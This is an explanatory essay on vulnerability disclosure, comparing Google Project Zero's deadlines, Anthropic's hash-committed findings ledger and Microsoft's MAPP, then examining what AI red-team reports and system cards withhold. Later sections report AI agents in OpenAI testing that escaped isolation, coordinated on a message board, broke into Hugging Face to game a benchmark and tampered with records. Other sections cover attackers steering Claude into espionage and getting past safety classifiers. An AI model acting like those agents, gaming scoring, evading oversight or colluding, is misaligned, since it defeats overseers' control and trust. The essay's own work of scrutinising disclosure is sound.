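Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Its researchers used to let vendors choose when a flaw became public. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes then took more than six months and some never came, so the team began setting deadlines. From 2021 to November 2026 it followed a "90 + 30" rule:

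1. On day 0, Project Zero sent the vendor a private report with full technical details.
2. If the vendor released a fix by day 90, the team waited another 30 days for users to install it, then published the details.
3. If the vendor promised a fix within 14 days of the deadline, the team could allow the extra time, but it still published by day 120.
4. Otherwise it published on day 90, even though users had no fix.

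Project Zero gave vendors only seven days to patch a flaw that attackers were already using. By July 2025, it had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before a patch was available.

That month the team started a trial called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical detail. On the six-level scale, this covers level one and part of level two, since owners don't learn which versions are affected.

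The trial addresses a delay that Tim Willis of Project Zero calls the "upstream patch gap". As with Linux, a fix protects phone owners only after the phone's manufacturer has added it to its own software and sent out an update. If the flaw is in a graphics chip's driver, the manufacturer may not know to ask the chip company for a fix without a public notice.

For example, on September 1, 2025, Project Zero reported a flaw in the code that Samsung phones use to open images. Under the trial, the notice was due by about September 8. Samsung fixed the flaw on October 7, and the first phone known to have the fix, an S24 Ultra, got it on October 28. The technical details were due on November 6, 30 days after the fix but nine days after that phone got it.

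The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that a notice that doesn't say how severe a flaw is could cause needless panic, and that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that about half of the flaws listed at the time were in Google products. Project Zero's record since then also suggests that it doesn't exempt Google. On November 3, 2026, it listed six reports whose deadline had passed without a fix, and five concerned Google's Android system or its Pixel phones.

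### Did fixes come faster?

In Google Project Zero's public tables, the median fix took 75 days for flaws reported between June and December 2025 and 42 days for those reported in 2026. This drop may overstate the improvement, because 50 of the 2026 reports were still open in early November and the median therefore leaves out many of the slow fixes.

A fairer comparison uses only reports that are at least 90 days old and counts the overdue ones as slow. The median then falls only from about 11 weeks to about 10. The mix of products also changed. The 2026 list includes four flaws in FreeType, an open-source program for displaying fonts, and its developers fixed each within four days. Samsung's phone division slowed from a median of about 55 days to 76. Microsoft typically took more than 90 days in 2025 but fixed its two flaws from 2026 in 8 and 19 days.

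The longer record gives no sign that the trial helped either. In the decade before the trial, vendors fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days. They fixed about two thirds of the flaws in the 2025 list that quickly, and 80% of the older reports in the 2026 list. But Project Zero was sending far more reports by then, which may have hidden an improvement.

None of this measures the upstream gap itself. The tables' column for the first user device known to be protected is marked "unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixed flaws in the 2026 list. For the other 11, the device was protected on the day of the fix, mostly because the vendor updates its users directly. The trial may have shortened the gap for phones, but we can't tell from these data.

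### Shorter deadlines

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced a simpler rule called "Full X" on November 13, 2026. Project Zero now publishes the details of a vulnerability X days after reporting it, whether or not there is a fix. X is 90 for now and will fall to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028.

Silvanovich gives three reasons, all related to AI. Attackers are now more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is still fixing it. They can also turn a patch into an exploit so quickly that 30 days of silence after the patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. And Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one is fixed.

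Here is how the Samsung flaw would have fared under each rule:

| Rule | Details due | Compared with the fix | Compared with the first known protected phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 + 30 | November 6 | 30 days after | 9 days after |
| Full 90 | November 30 | 54 days after | 33 days after |
| Full 60 | October 31 | 24 days after | 3 days after |
| Full 30 | October 1 | 6 days before | 27 days before |

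If the vendor fixes a flaw before day 60, Full 90 keeps the details secret for longer than the old rule did. This rewards fast vendors, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that secrecy after a patch is worthless. Defenders who want the details to write detection rules also have to wait, unless the vendor asks Project Zero to publish early.

Vendors had warned that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also said it could lead vendors to handle Project Zero's reports before more serious ones, and that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. These worries seem reasonable. Of the 46 flaws reported in 2026 that were at least 90 days old, vendors had fixed 21 within 60 days and only 15 within 30. Unless vendors get much faster by 2028, Project Zero will publish most of the flaws it reports before they are fixed.

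### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software and reports them privately to the projects' maintainers. Since May 2026 it has also kept a public ledger of these findings. Each entry starts as a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of a document that Anthropic can publish now and use later to prove that the document existed at the time and hasn't changed since.

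In a toy version, suppose a researcher commits to the word "key" without revealing it. She numbers the letters from A to Z as 1 to 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, and adds up the results. K is 11, E is 5 and Y is 25, so the total is 11 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 25 × 3 = 96. She publishes 96. When she reveals the word a month later, anyone can repeat the sum.

This toy fingerprint has two weaknesses. The first is that the researcher could change her story, because "Bell" also comes to 96. Real hash functions produce such long and unpredictable fingerprints that nobody can find a second document to match. The second is that a reader could test every word in the dictionary and list the ones that match. A real hash doesn't prevent this if the hidden text is short and guessable, like the title of Anthropic's lattice paper. Anthropic's ledger avoids this because each hash covers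 a long document, which, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, includes the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it.

Project Zero and Anthropic made nearly opposite choices about what to reveal while a flaw is still secret:

| Stage | Project Zero | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the report | Nothing | Hash and commitment date |
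| After the report | Vendor, product, report date and deadline | Also the status, date of discovery and severity ratings |
| When the waiting period ends | Technical details | Also the project, the type of flaw and, normally, the document behind the hash |

A phone manufacturer can act on Project Zero's notice, but a project's users can't act on Anthropic's ledger because they can't tell which entries concern them. Attackers can't use the ledger to choose a target either. This difference between the notice and the ledger matters more now than when the trial began. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint", but an attacker could also use a public list with 14 reports about Apple's image software from a single day to decide where to send an AI agent.

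Once Anthropic reveals a document, the hash proves that Anthropic had exactly that text by the time the hash was published, so it can't quietly rewrite a finding or lower an exaggerated severity rating afterwards. But the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash was published, which only someone who saved the page can confirm. The ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

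The hash also can't show that a flaw is real, that Anthropic found it first or that the maintainer received the report. A false report can be hashed too. Google's zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, gave evidence about the circuits while they were still secret. The ledger can't show what Anthropic left out, but Anthropic never removes a hash, so outsiders can count the withdrawn entries even if they never see their contents.

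### Counting the fixes

Anthropic gave these figures on November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls the 5,087 "disclosed", but this means they were reported privately to maintainers, as a post from Openwall (2026) noted about an earlier count. Of these, 3,225 were reported without a check by one of the outside firms.

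A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported only 217 fixes and called the results "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traced the difference to two sets of figures on Anthropic's site. The dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, while only 217 ledger entries are marked "fixed".

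Anthropic holds back details for a while after a patch, which can explain part of this gap but can't easily explain all of it. The dashboard already showed 421 patched flaws in early September, and the 45-day wait then in force would normally have ended for all of them by November. Anthropic was probably also late in updating or publishing entries. VulnCheck itself found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, which suggests that 217 is too low.

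The repair rate depends even more on which total is used. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings gives 0.6%, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Dividing 629 by the 5,087 reported gives 12%. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for two of its own findings that are the same flaw, but VulnCheck took the jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Garrity's September review offers better evidence of rediscovery, since it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

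VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, but its complaint about the burden on maintainers is sound. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and another six were of low severity. Since late October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be filed publicly because it gets so many. Too many private reports can therefore lead a project to give up secrecy even if nobody has decided that publication is safer.

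### A deadline most people miss

Project Zero's deadline worked partly because vendors rarely missed it. The team argued that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, who usually have to combine several flaws and do a lot of extra work to make an attack reliable. This argument depends on few flaws being published unfixed and on attacks requiring that extra work, and AI agents are reducing that work.

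Anthropic faces much larger numbers. If it had published every reported flaw on November 2, about 4,450 would have had no known patch, although some of those were not real vulnerabilities. Roughly 100 patches were arriving each month, so the rest would take more than three years at that pace. Maintainers will reject many reports, but not enough to clear the queue within 90 days.

Anthropic could enforce the deadline and hand attackers a long list of unfixed flaws, or ignore it and teach maintainers that it doesn't matter. The company had already drifted towards ignoring it. In June, Garrity counted ten findings in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that were past 90 days and still unrevealed. On November 16, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers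 30 more days.

The same announcement cut the deadline for new reports. From January 1, 2027, maintainers will have 30 days to fix critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Anthropic says it can't expect 90 days of secrecy because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. That is a good reason to want faster repairs, but it doesn't help maintainers work faster. Anthropic includes suggested patches with its reports where it can, though these need checking too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models from mid-2026 patch six difficult flaws and found that the patches seldom closed every route to attack without breaking something else. Newer models may do better.

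Anthropic can also hold reports back until a maintainer has time for them. Its policy is to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many findings. This makes each deadline more realistic, but maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, and someone else may find those flaws in the meantime.

Partial disclosure is a compromise when a deadline arrives without a fix. The publisher could name the product, explain the effect and suggest a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature, but withhold the method until a second date. This would protect open-source software only modestly, since agents can often reproduce a crash from a short description. It would still be safer than publishing thousands of ready-made reproduction steps, and owners would know about the flaw.

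### Early access for chosen defenders

Some defenders can use the full version before everyone else. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has sent security companies technical details of flaws shortly before the monthly patches, so they can prepare detection rules for their customers. Microsoft now gives new partners six hours' notice. Partners with a good record and no legal duty to report flaws to others can get 24 hours, and experienced partners who share data get five days. A few trusted companies also help test the protections.

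In July 2025, attackers broke into more than 400 systems through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reported that the first attempts came on July 7, hours after some MAPP partners had received the details and before the public patch. Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked them. The timing is suspicious, but a researcher had demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in May, so attackers may have learned of it some other way. Still, Microsoft had expelled a Chinese partner in 2012 for leaking a proof of concept, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025).

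Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that Microsoft then restricted partners in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to the government. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme. According to Windows Central, they would get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patches, instead of proof-of-concept code in advance. The restriction makes sense even if nobody leaked anything, because a company can't promise secrecy if the law requires it to tell someone. But the companies' customers, who run the same Microsoft software as everyone else, will now be protected later.

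The size of the group matters as much as who is in it. Suppose each partner has an independent 1% chance of leaking a flaw during a five-day head start. With ten partners, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With a hundred, roughly the size of MAPP in 2025, it is about 63%. If the risk is spread evenly over the five days, a six-hour head start reduces that 63% to about 5%. A partner that deliberately passes everything on will still do so immediately, but attackers gain only six hours. The drawback is that honest partners have six hours to write and test a rule instead of five days.

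Project Zero declines to share its reports with affected third parties. It says such arrangements increase the risk of leaks, slow down patches and have inconsistent rules about who is included. Google's other teams normally don't see its reports early, unless the flaw is in a Google product. This is fairer than MAPP, but security companies can't prepare protection in advance, as some did for React2Shell.

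Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to scan their own software for flaws, before it offered models of that class more widely. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported in June that they had found more than 10,000 flaws and that the programme was expanding. Leaks are less of a worry here than in MAPP, because a company that finds a flaw in its own product has good reason to keep it secret until it has a patch.

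The confidentiality agreements that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had asked for caused problems, because a flaw in a shared component also affects companies outside the programme. Anthropic later loosened the agreements so that partners could warn others, according to Tech Brew. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators had privately pressed for the change because most of them were outside the programme.

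Outsiders also can't judge how well Glasswing works inside the partner companies. The public ledger covers only open-source flaws, so it leaves out any that partners find and quietly patch in their own products. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

A head start for 50 large organisations also leaves smaller ones exposed if attackers get similar tools in the meantime. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals in October and created three levels of access. Wider access is fairer, but Anthropic has to vet more people, any of whom could misuse the tool or lose control of an account.

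### What to settle in advance

When a publisher first reports a flaw, it should state a release date and say what it will publish then if there is no fix. If it waits until something goes wrong, it will have to negotiate under pressure, often with a vendor that wants more time. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is unclear about what comes out when. Anthropic aims to share details after 30 days or once a patch is out, whichever is earlier, but also to wait 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details. If a maintainer patches a serious flaw on day 10, readers could expect details on day 10, day 30 or day 40. The policy would be clearer if it specified which details come out on each day.

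Some events should bring the publication date forward. Anthropic and Project Zero both switch to a seven-day deadline when attackers are using a flaw, and may publish sooner if someone else has made the details public. Both cite rediscovery as a reason for shorter deadlines, but neither has an explicit rule for when a second researcher privately reports the same flaw to the vendor. The vendor usually learns of this first, so the publisher should ask the vendor in advance to share news of any matching report.

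For the door controller, a schedule might look like this, with a report to the manufacturer on March 1:

| Trigger | What the researcher publishes |
| --- | --- |
| March 8 | The product's name and the two dates below |
| April 30 | Affected versions, effect, workaround and log traces, with or without a fix |
| May 30 | The method |
| Someone is exploiting the flaw | Everything due on April 30, plus indicators of compromise, within seven days |
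| Someone else reports the same flaw | Everything due on April 30, within 14 days |

Owners have a month between the last two dates to install a fix, but a publisher could shorten that gap if a public patch already reveals the method. Telling the manufacturer the schedule in March matters more than the exact timing.

Someone also has to be responsible for applying the schedule. Nobody took responsibility for this with the H5N1 papers, and the botulinum team kept control of a secret that held back its scientific rivals. The person who can grant extensions should therefore not benefit from the delay, and should have a deputy in case an attack begins while they are away. They should also publish the reason for each extension. Google Project Zero keeps a public list of its exceptions, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists only five in 12 years.

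## What AI red-team reports publish and leave out

An AI company that tests its own model is both the researcher and the vendor. It alone decides what to publish, and outsiders often can't tell what it left out. By contrast, when a researcher finds a flaw in someone else's software, either side can go public if it thinks the other is hiding something.

The main public document is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually on the day of release. Developers also publish separate reports on a single ability or on misuse. These documents contain three kinds of finding:

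| Finding | What outsiders need to know | What could help an attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has a dangerous ability | The task, the number of attempts, the success and error rates, and how people or other models did | Dangerous answers in biology, or details of unpatched software flaws |
| Someone can defeat a safeguard | Which protection failed, how much skill and effort it took, what got through, and whether it is fixed | The wording or procedure that worked |
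| Someone misused the model, or it acted harmfully by itself | What happened, who was affected, how the developer noticed, and traces that others can search for | Working code, prompts, and how the operation avoided detection |

The method for defeating a safeguard is often just text, so publishing the method (level five) also publishes the working tool (level six). But an attacker needs the model itself to use its dangerous abilities, and a description of the test is little use without it. A developer can therefore often prevent more harm by restricting the model than by editing the report.

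### Scores without the questions

When developers test a model for dangerous abilities, they usually publish the scores but not the questions. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 that August gave scores on unpublished virology questions. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one hacking test but none of the 13 in a newer one.

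An attacker learns almost nothing from these numbers. Other readers don't learn much either, since they would find it hard to judge how worrying 63% is without seeing which answers earned marks. Developers also have another reason to hide test questions, which is that later models may train on them once they are public, and a high score then means less.

Sometimes a developer publishes only its conclusion. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company wrote that the evidence is no longer certain for current models, so it restricted a wide range of biology questions on models such as Claude Fable 5. Readers can't judge this conclusion unless they know where the threshold is and how close each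 model came. Anthropic could publish both, as reporting standards such as STREAM recommend, without telling anyone how to do the research.

### The Mythos Preview report

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing on the same day in April 2026. That day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explained how the company had tested the model. The report said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of its findings. It left out the details of the rest because publishing them would be "irresponsible".

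Much of the evidence for Mythos Preview's ability could be published without revealing secrets. Carlini and colleagues had given an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of Firefox flaws that the browser's developers had since fixed. It produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets, and the older models took control of none.

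The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and also found several dozen other problems.

For some flaws that already had patches, they went as far as level five, describing at length how the model had turned Linux flaws into full control of a machine. The tests of AI agents suggest that this step is the hardest to rebuild. Publishing it would have been a poor choice for a week-old patch. It was easier to defend here because one of the flaws had had a public fix since October 2024, although some owners never update their machines.

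For a few unpatched flaws, they gave a general description and a hash commitment to the full report, a method Anthropic's public ledger now uses. They promised to release each full report within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They acknowledged that withholding the reports made some of their claims hard to verify.

An unpatched flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps cloud customers apart when they share a computer, shows how difficult it is to write such a description. Carlini and colleagues didn't name the product, but they disclosed that it was in commercial use, that it was written in a memory-safe language, and that the flaw was in one of the few places where such a language allows unsafe operations. Few products fit that description, and an attacker with a capable agent could search the unsafe parts of each one, so leaving out the name may have protected the product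 less than it seemed to. Carlini and colleagues also disclosed that Mythos Preview had failed to build a working exploit for the flaw, which made their claim more modest without helping attackers.

### Numbers that would have revealed no flaw

Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but had shown the public only a "highlight reel". In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, they complained that outsiders didn't know how often the model reported nonexistent flaws. Other researchers had found that similar models catch nearly every real bug but also invent plausible ones in code that has already been fixed.

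How useful the model is depends heavily on its false-alarm rate. Suppose it reports 1,000 flaws and an expert needs two hours to check each one. If 900 are real, the expert spends a little over two hours per real flaw. If only 100 are real, that rises to 20 hours, and an overworked maintainer might reasonably ignore the whole list.

Carlini and colleagues published one check by outsiders. Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. This agreement rate measures how well the model tells serious flaws from minor ones, but not how many of its reports were false. Anthropic also sent the reviewers the findings that seemed most severe, so the 198 were not a random sample of the model's thousands of findings.

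The criticism is weaker for memory errors, which the team mostly concentrated on. A standard tool can confirm these by detecting the faulty memory access when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they hadn't yet seen a false positive from this test in their work on FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Other types of flaw, such as a missing permission check, may have no such automatic test.

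By November, Anthropic's own figures gave a partial measure of how often the model's findings were correct. Outside firms had confirmed about 94% of the findings they reviewed, but the model had already filtered those findings, so its raw output could contain a much higher share of false alarms. Anthropic could measure that share by running the model on code with known flaws, then on the repaired versions, and counting the false alarms. Publishing the result would reveal nothing about any unpatched product.

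Schneier and Lie also wanted to know how much of an advance Mythos Preview was. The security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. Aisle had given those models the relevant code, which is much easier than searching a whole project, so its result doesn't show that they could have found the flaws on their own. But Anthropic had compared Mythos Preview mainly with its own earlier models. If Anthropic had also tested other companies' public models on the same set of old flaws, readers could have seen how far ahead Mythos Preview was and how soon attackers might catch up.

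Besides numbers, Schneier and Lie asked for independent auditing and funded access for academic researchers. An auditor could check the withheld 99% without publishing any of it. One reader of the essay pointed out that wider access to the model carries more risk, because a professor may share it with graduate students.

### When a safeguard fails

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes attempts by Chinese AI laboratories to extract Claude's hidden reasoning to use in training their own models. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic wrote that the vast majority failed, but some worked and the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger operation.

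"Some" could mean 12 of the 12,000 requests or 600 of them, since the vast majority would have failed either way. An attacker would need about a thousand tries per success in the first case but only about twenty in the second, which would make the safeguard much weaker. Anthropic could have given the number without revealing any of the techniques.

The report also describes, in one sentence, a technique that worked for someone else. Publishing it does little harm if Anthropic has blocked it, but other companies' safeguards may have the same weakness. Those companies needed to learn about the technique before the public did. With most software products, by contrast, only one vendor has to fix a flaw.

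Anthropic drew a more reassuring conclusion about its biological safeguards, which use programs called classifiers to screen requests and block dangerous ones. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, but the classifiers on stronger models limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic took this as evidence that its safeguards were robust in the areas they were designed for.

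But the company could only report cases it had noticed, so its report would have missed another researcher who got past the classifiers on a stronger model without attracting attention. A better measure would be the percentage of dangerous requests that the classifiers miss in a test by outside experts. If the company published that percentage with a description of the experts' skill and the time they had, readers could judge how strong the protection was without learning how to get round it.

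Blocking a request may also just move it to another model. In another case, a platform for life scientists automatically sent a competitor's more permissive model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic told the affected companies about its findings. The public report didn't name them, and most readers didn't need the names, since only those companies could change their models.

### The espionage report

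In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on companies and governments. Two months later, it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

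The report described six phases of the operation and explained in general terms how the group had persuaded Claude to take part. It did not name the victims or the hacking tools, and it gave no indicators of compromise. Security professionals were unimpressed. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont as writing, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." He added that the techniques were all standard and that existing products could detect them.

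According to the technology news site The Stack, a hacker known as djnn said such reports normally contain the attackers' domain names, the fingerprints of their files, the tools they used and advice for possible victims. The Stack noted that the security company Volexity had published indicators a month earlier, in a report on another group that it believed was using AI.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He said the indicators were "not something that we wanted to share with the general public", but didn't give a reason in the interview.

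There can be good reasons to keep indicators private, since publishing a server's address gives the attackers reason to stop using it and may interfere with an investigation. However, Anthropic had banned the group's accounts in September, so by November the hackers knew that someone had caught them. Private sharing probably protected large companies and the customers of security firms that had agreements with Anthropic. Other organisations had no way to search their own logs for this group.

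Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted far more detail, including prompts, code samples, failures and where the operation had run into difficulty. Publishing the prompts and code could have directly helped other attackers. Information about failures carries less risk, although a clever attacker might learn what to fix. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, but did not give error rates. Those rates would have helped defenders judge how close such attacks were to running without people.

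The figure of 80 to 90% also needed more explanation. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. The percentage apparently covers only the work done once that software existed. CyberScoop also reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had written that the group had targeted roughly 30. A table of how many organisations the group had scanned, attacked and entered would have made that mistake less likely, without identifying any of them.

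### What changed in the next report

Anthropic's September 2026 report was much more useful to defenders. It covered operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and listed indicators for several of them, including domains, network addresses and malware names. It also included snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

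When Anthropic reported on a network of fake dating apps, it published only the indicators it thought would help the wider community, and it sent Apple and Google the details of how the apps had evaded their reviews. This was sensible because only those two companies could tighten the reviews, and other fraudsters could have copied the method if it had been published.

Indicators may lose their value quickly, though. One Russian espionage group in the report used AI to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the group's agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. A file hash from that group might be useless within days. Anthropic had observed one of the dating network's servers in April, but the report came out in September. A short notice in April would have helped defenders more than a polished case study five months later,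 and Anthropic could still have published the case study.

The biology section left out more. Anthropic wrote that it was withholding the institutions, the countries, the specific biological agents and the research techniques. It said that the people involved were working scientists, that it did not claim they intended harm, and that identifying them could put them at risk. That is a good reason to leave out institutions and countries, but it doesn't explain withholding the agents and techniques. Anthropic also didn't withhold those consistently. Three of the five cases identify a virus or family of viruses, and one outlines the aims and main stages of the planned experiments.

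Those outlines are probably too general to help anyone in a laboratory. But readers can't tell whether Anthropic withheld the rest because it was dangerous or because it might identify someone. The reason matters to biosecurity agencies, which may need to know about the technique even if they have no interest in the scientist. Anthropic shared its findings on at least one case with government authorities.

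Developers can also reveal patterns without describing any single operation. In another analysis, Anthropic pooled 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separated the most dangerous users from the rest, and that the ability to organise AI agents to work together mattered more. That conclusion can help defenders decide what to watch for without giving attackers a method to copy.

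### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, the benchmark that tests whether they can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI agreed to let two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices. They spent six days there and published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

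OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and some seemed to end early. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had set up a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

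With this access, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's initial account, reported by The Decoder, was that they broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they were looking for a general way to cheat. A company that wanted to prevent another such attack would need to know this, because checking for impossible tasks might help more than hiding the answers better.

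The investigators also got better evidence by asking for it, which readers of a system card can't do. On their first visit, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They noted in their drafts that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler rule that picked up nearly every agent on the message board.

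OpenAI kept considerable control over what the public saw. METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. The report marks many of these cuts and gives a reason, most often the protection of intellectual property:

| What METR saw or wrote | What the public got |
| --- | --- |
| More than 100 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning in a private report | 30 verbatim extracts, with others paraphrased and marked as such |
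| How OpenAI had trained and used the main model | A note that OpenAI had removed some of this |
| The full name of the agent that organised much of the work | Part of the name, with a placeholder for the rest |
| Names of certain outside services | A note that nobody had yet publicly linked them to the incident |

The report still explains in some detail how the agents communicated and tampered with their records. So OpenAI let METR publish much of the method while removing information about its own technology. This may well have been the right choice for safety, since other companies run agents on similar systems and need to know what to look for. But it also shows that information left out of a report on an attack isn't always dangerous.

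METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Other reports could easily include the same kind of statement, so that readers know someone outside the company has seen the missing material and doesn't think it would change the findings.

The statement can't cover questions that METR wasn't allowed to investigate. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates, from June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were any good. These limits probably kept more from the public than the redactions did.

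METR disclosed other weaknesses in its investigation. The investigators couldn't run the model responsible for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case, this model's summary didn't make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled them elsewhere.

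METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It wrote that it knew, while negotiating the text, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stood by its conclusions, but an investigator who depends on an invitation is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of access.

### What the law lets developers remove

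California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish information about each new model. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A system card can meet the requirement in either state if it includes the required information, according to the law firms ZwillGen and Morrison Foerster, the latter in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act.

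All three allow developers to publish less than they know:

| | California | New York | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a developer may remove | What it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | The same | What would weaken safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Who learns more than the public | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
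| What they receive | Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, and incident reports | Similar summaries, normally every three months, and incident reports | The full safety framework and model report |

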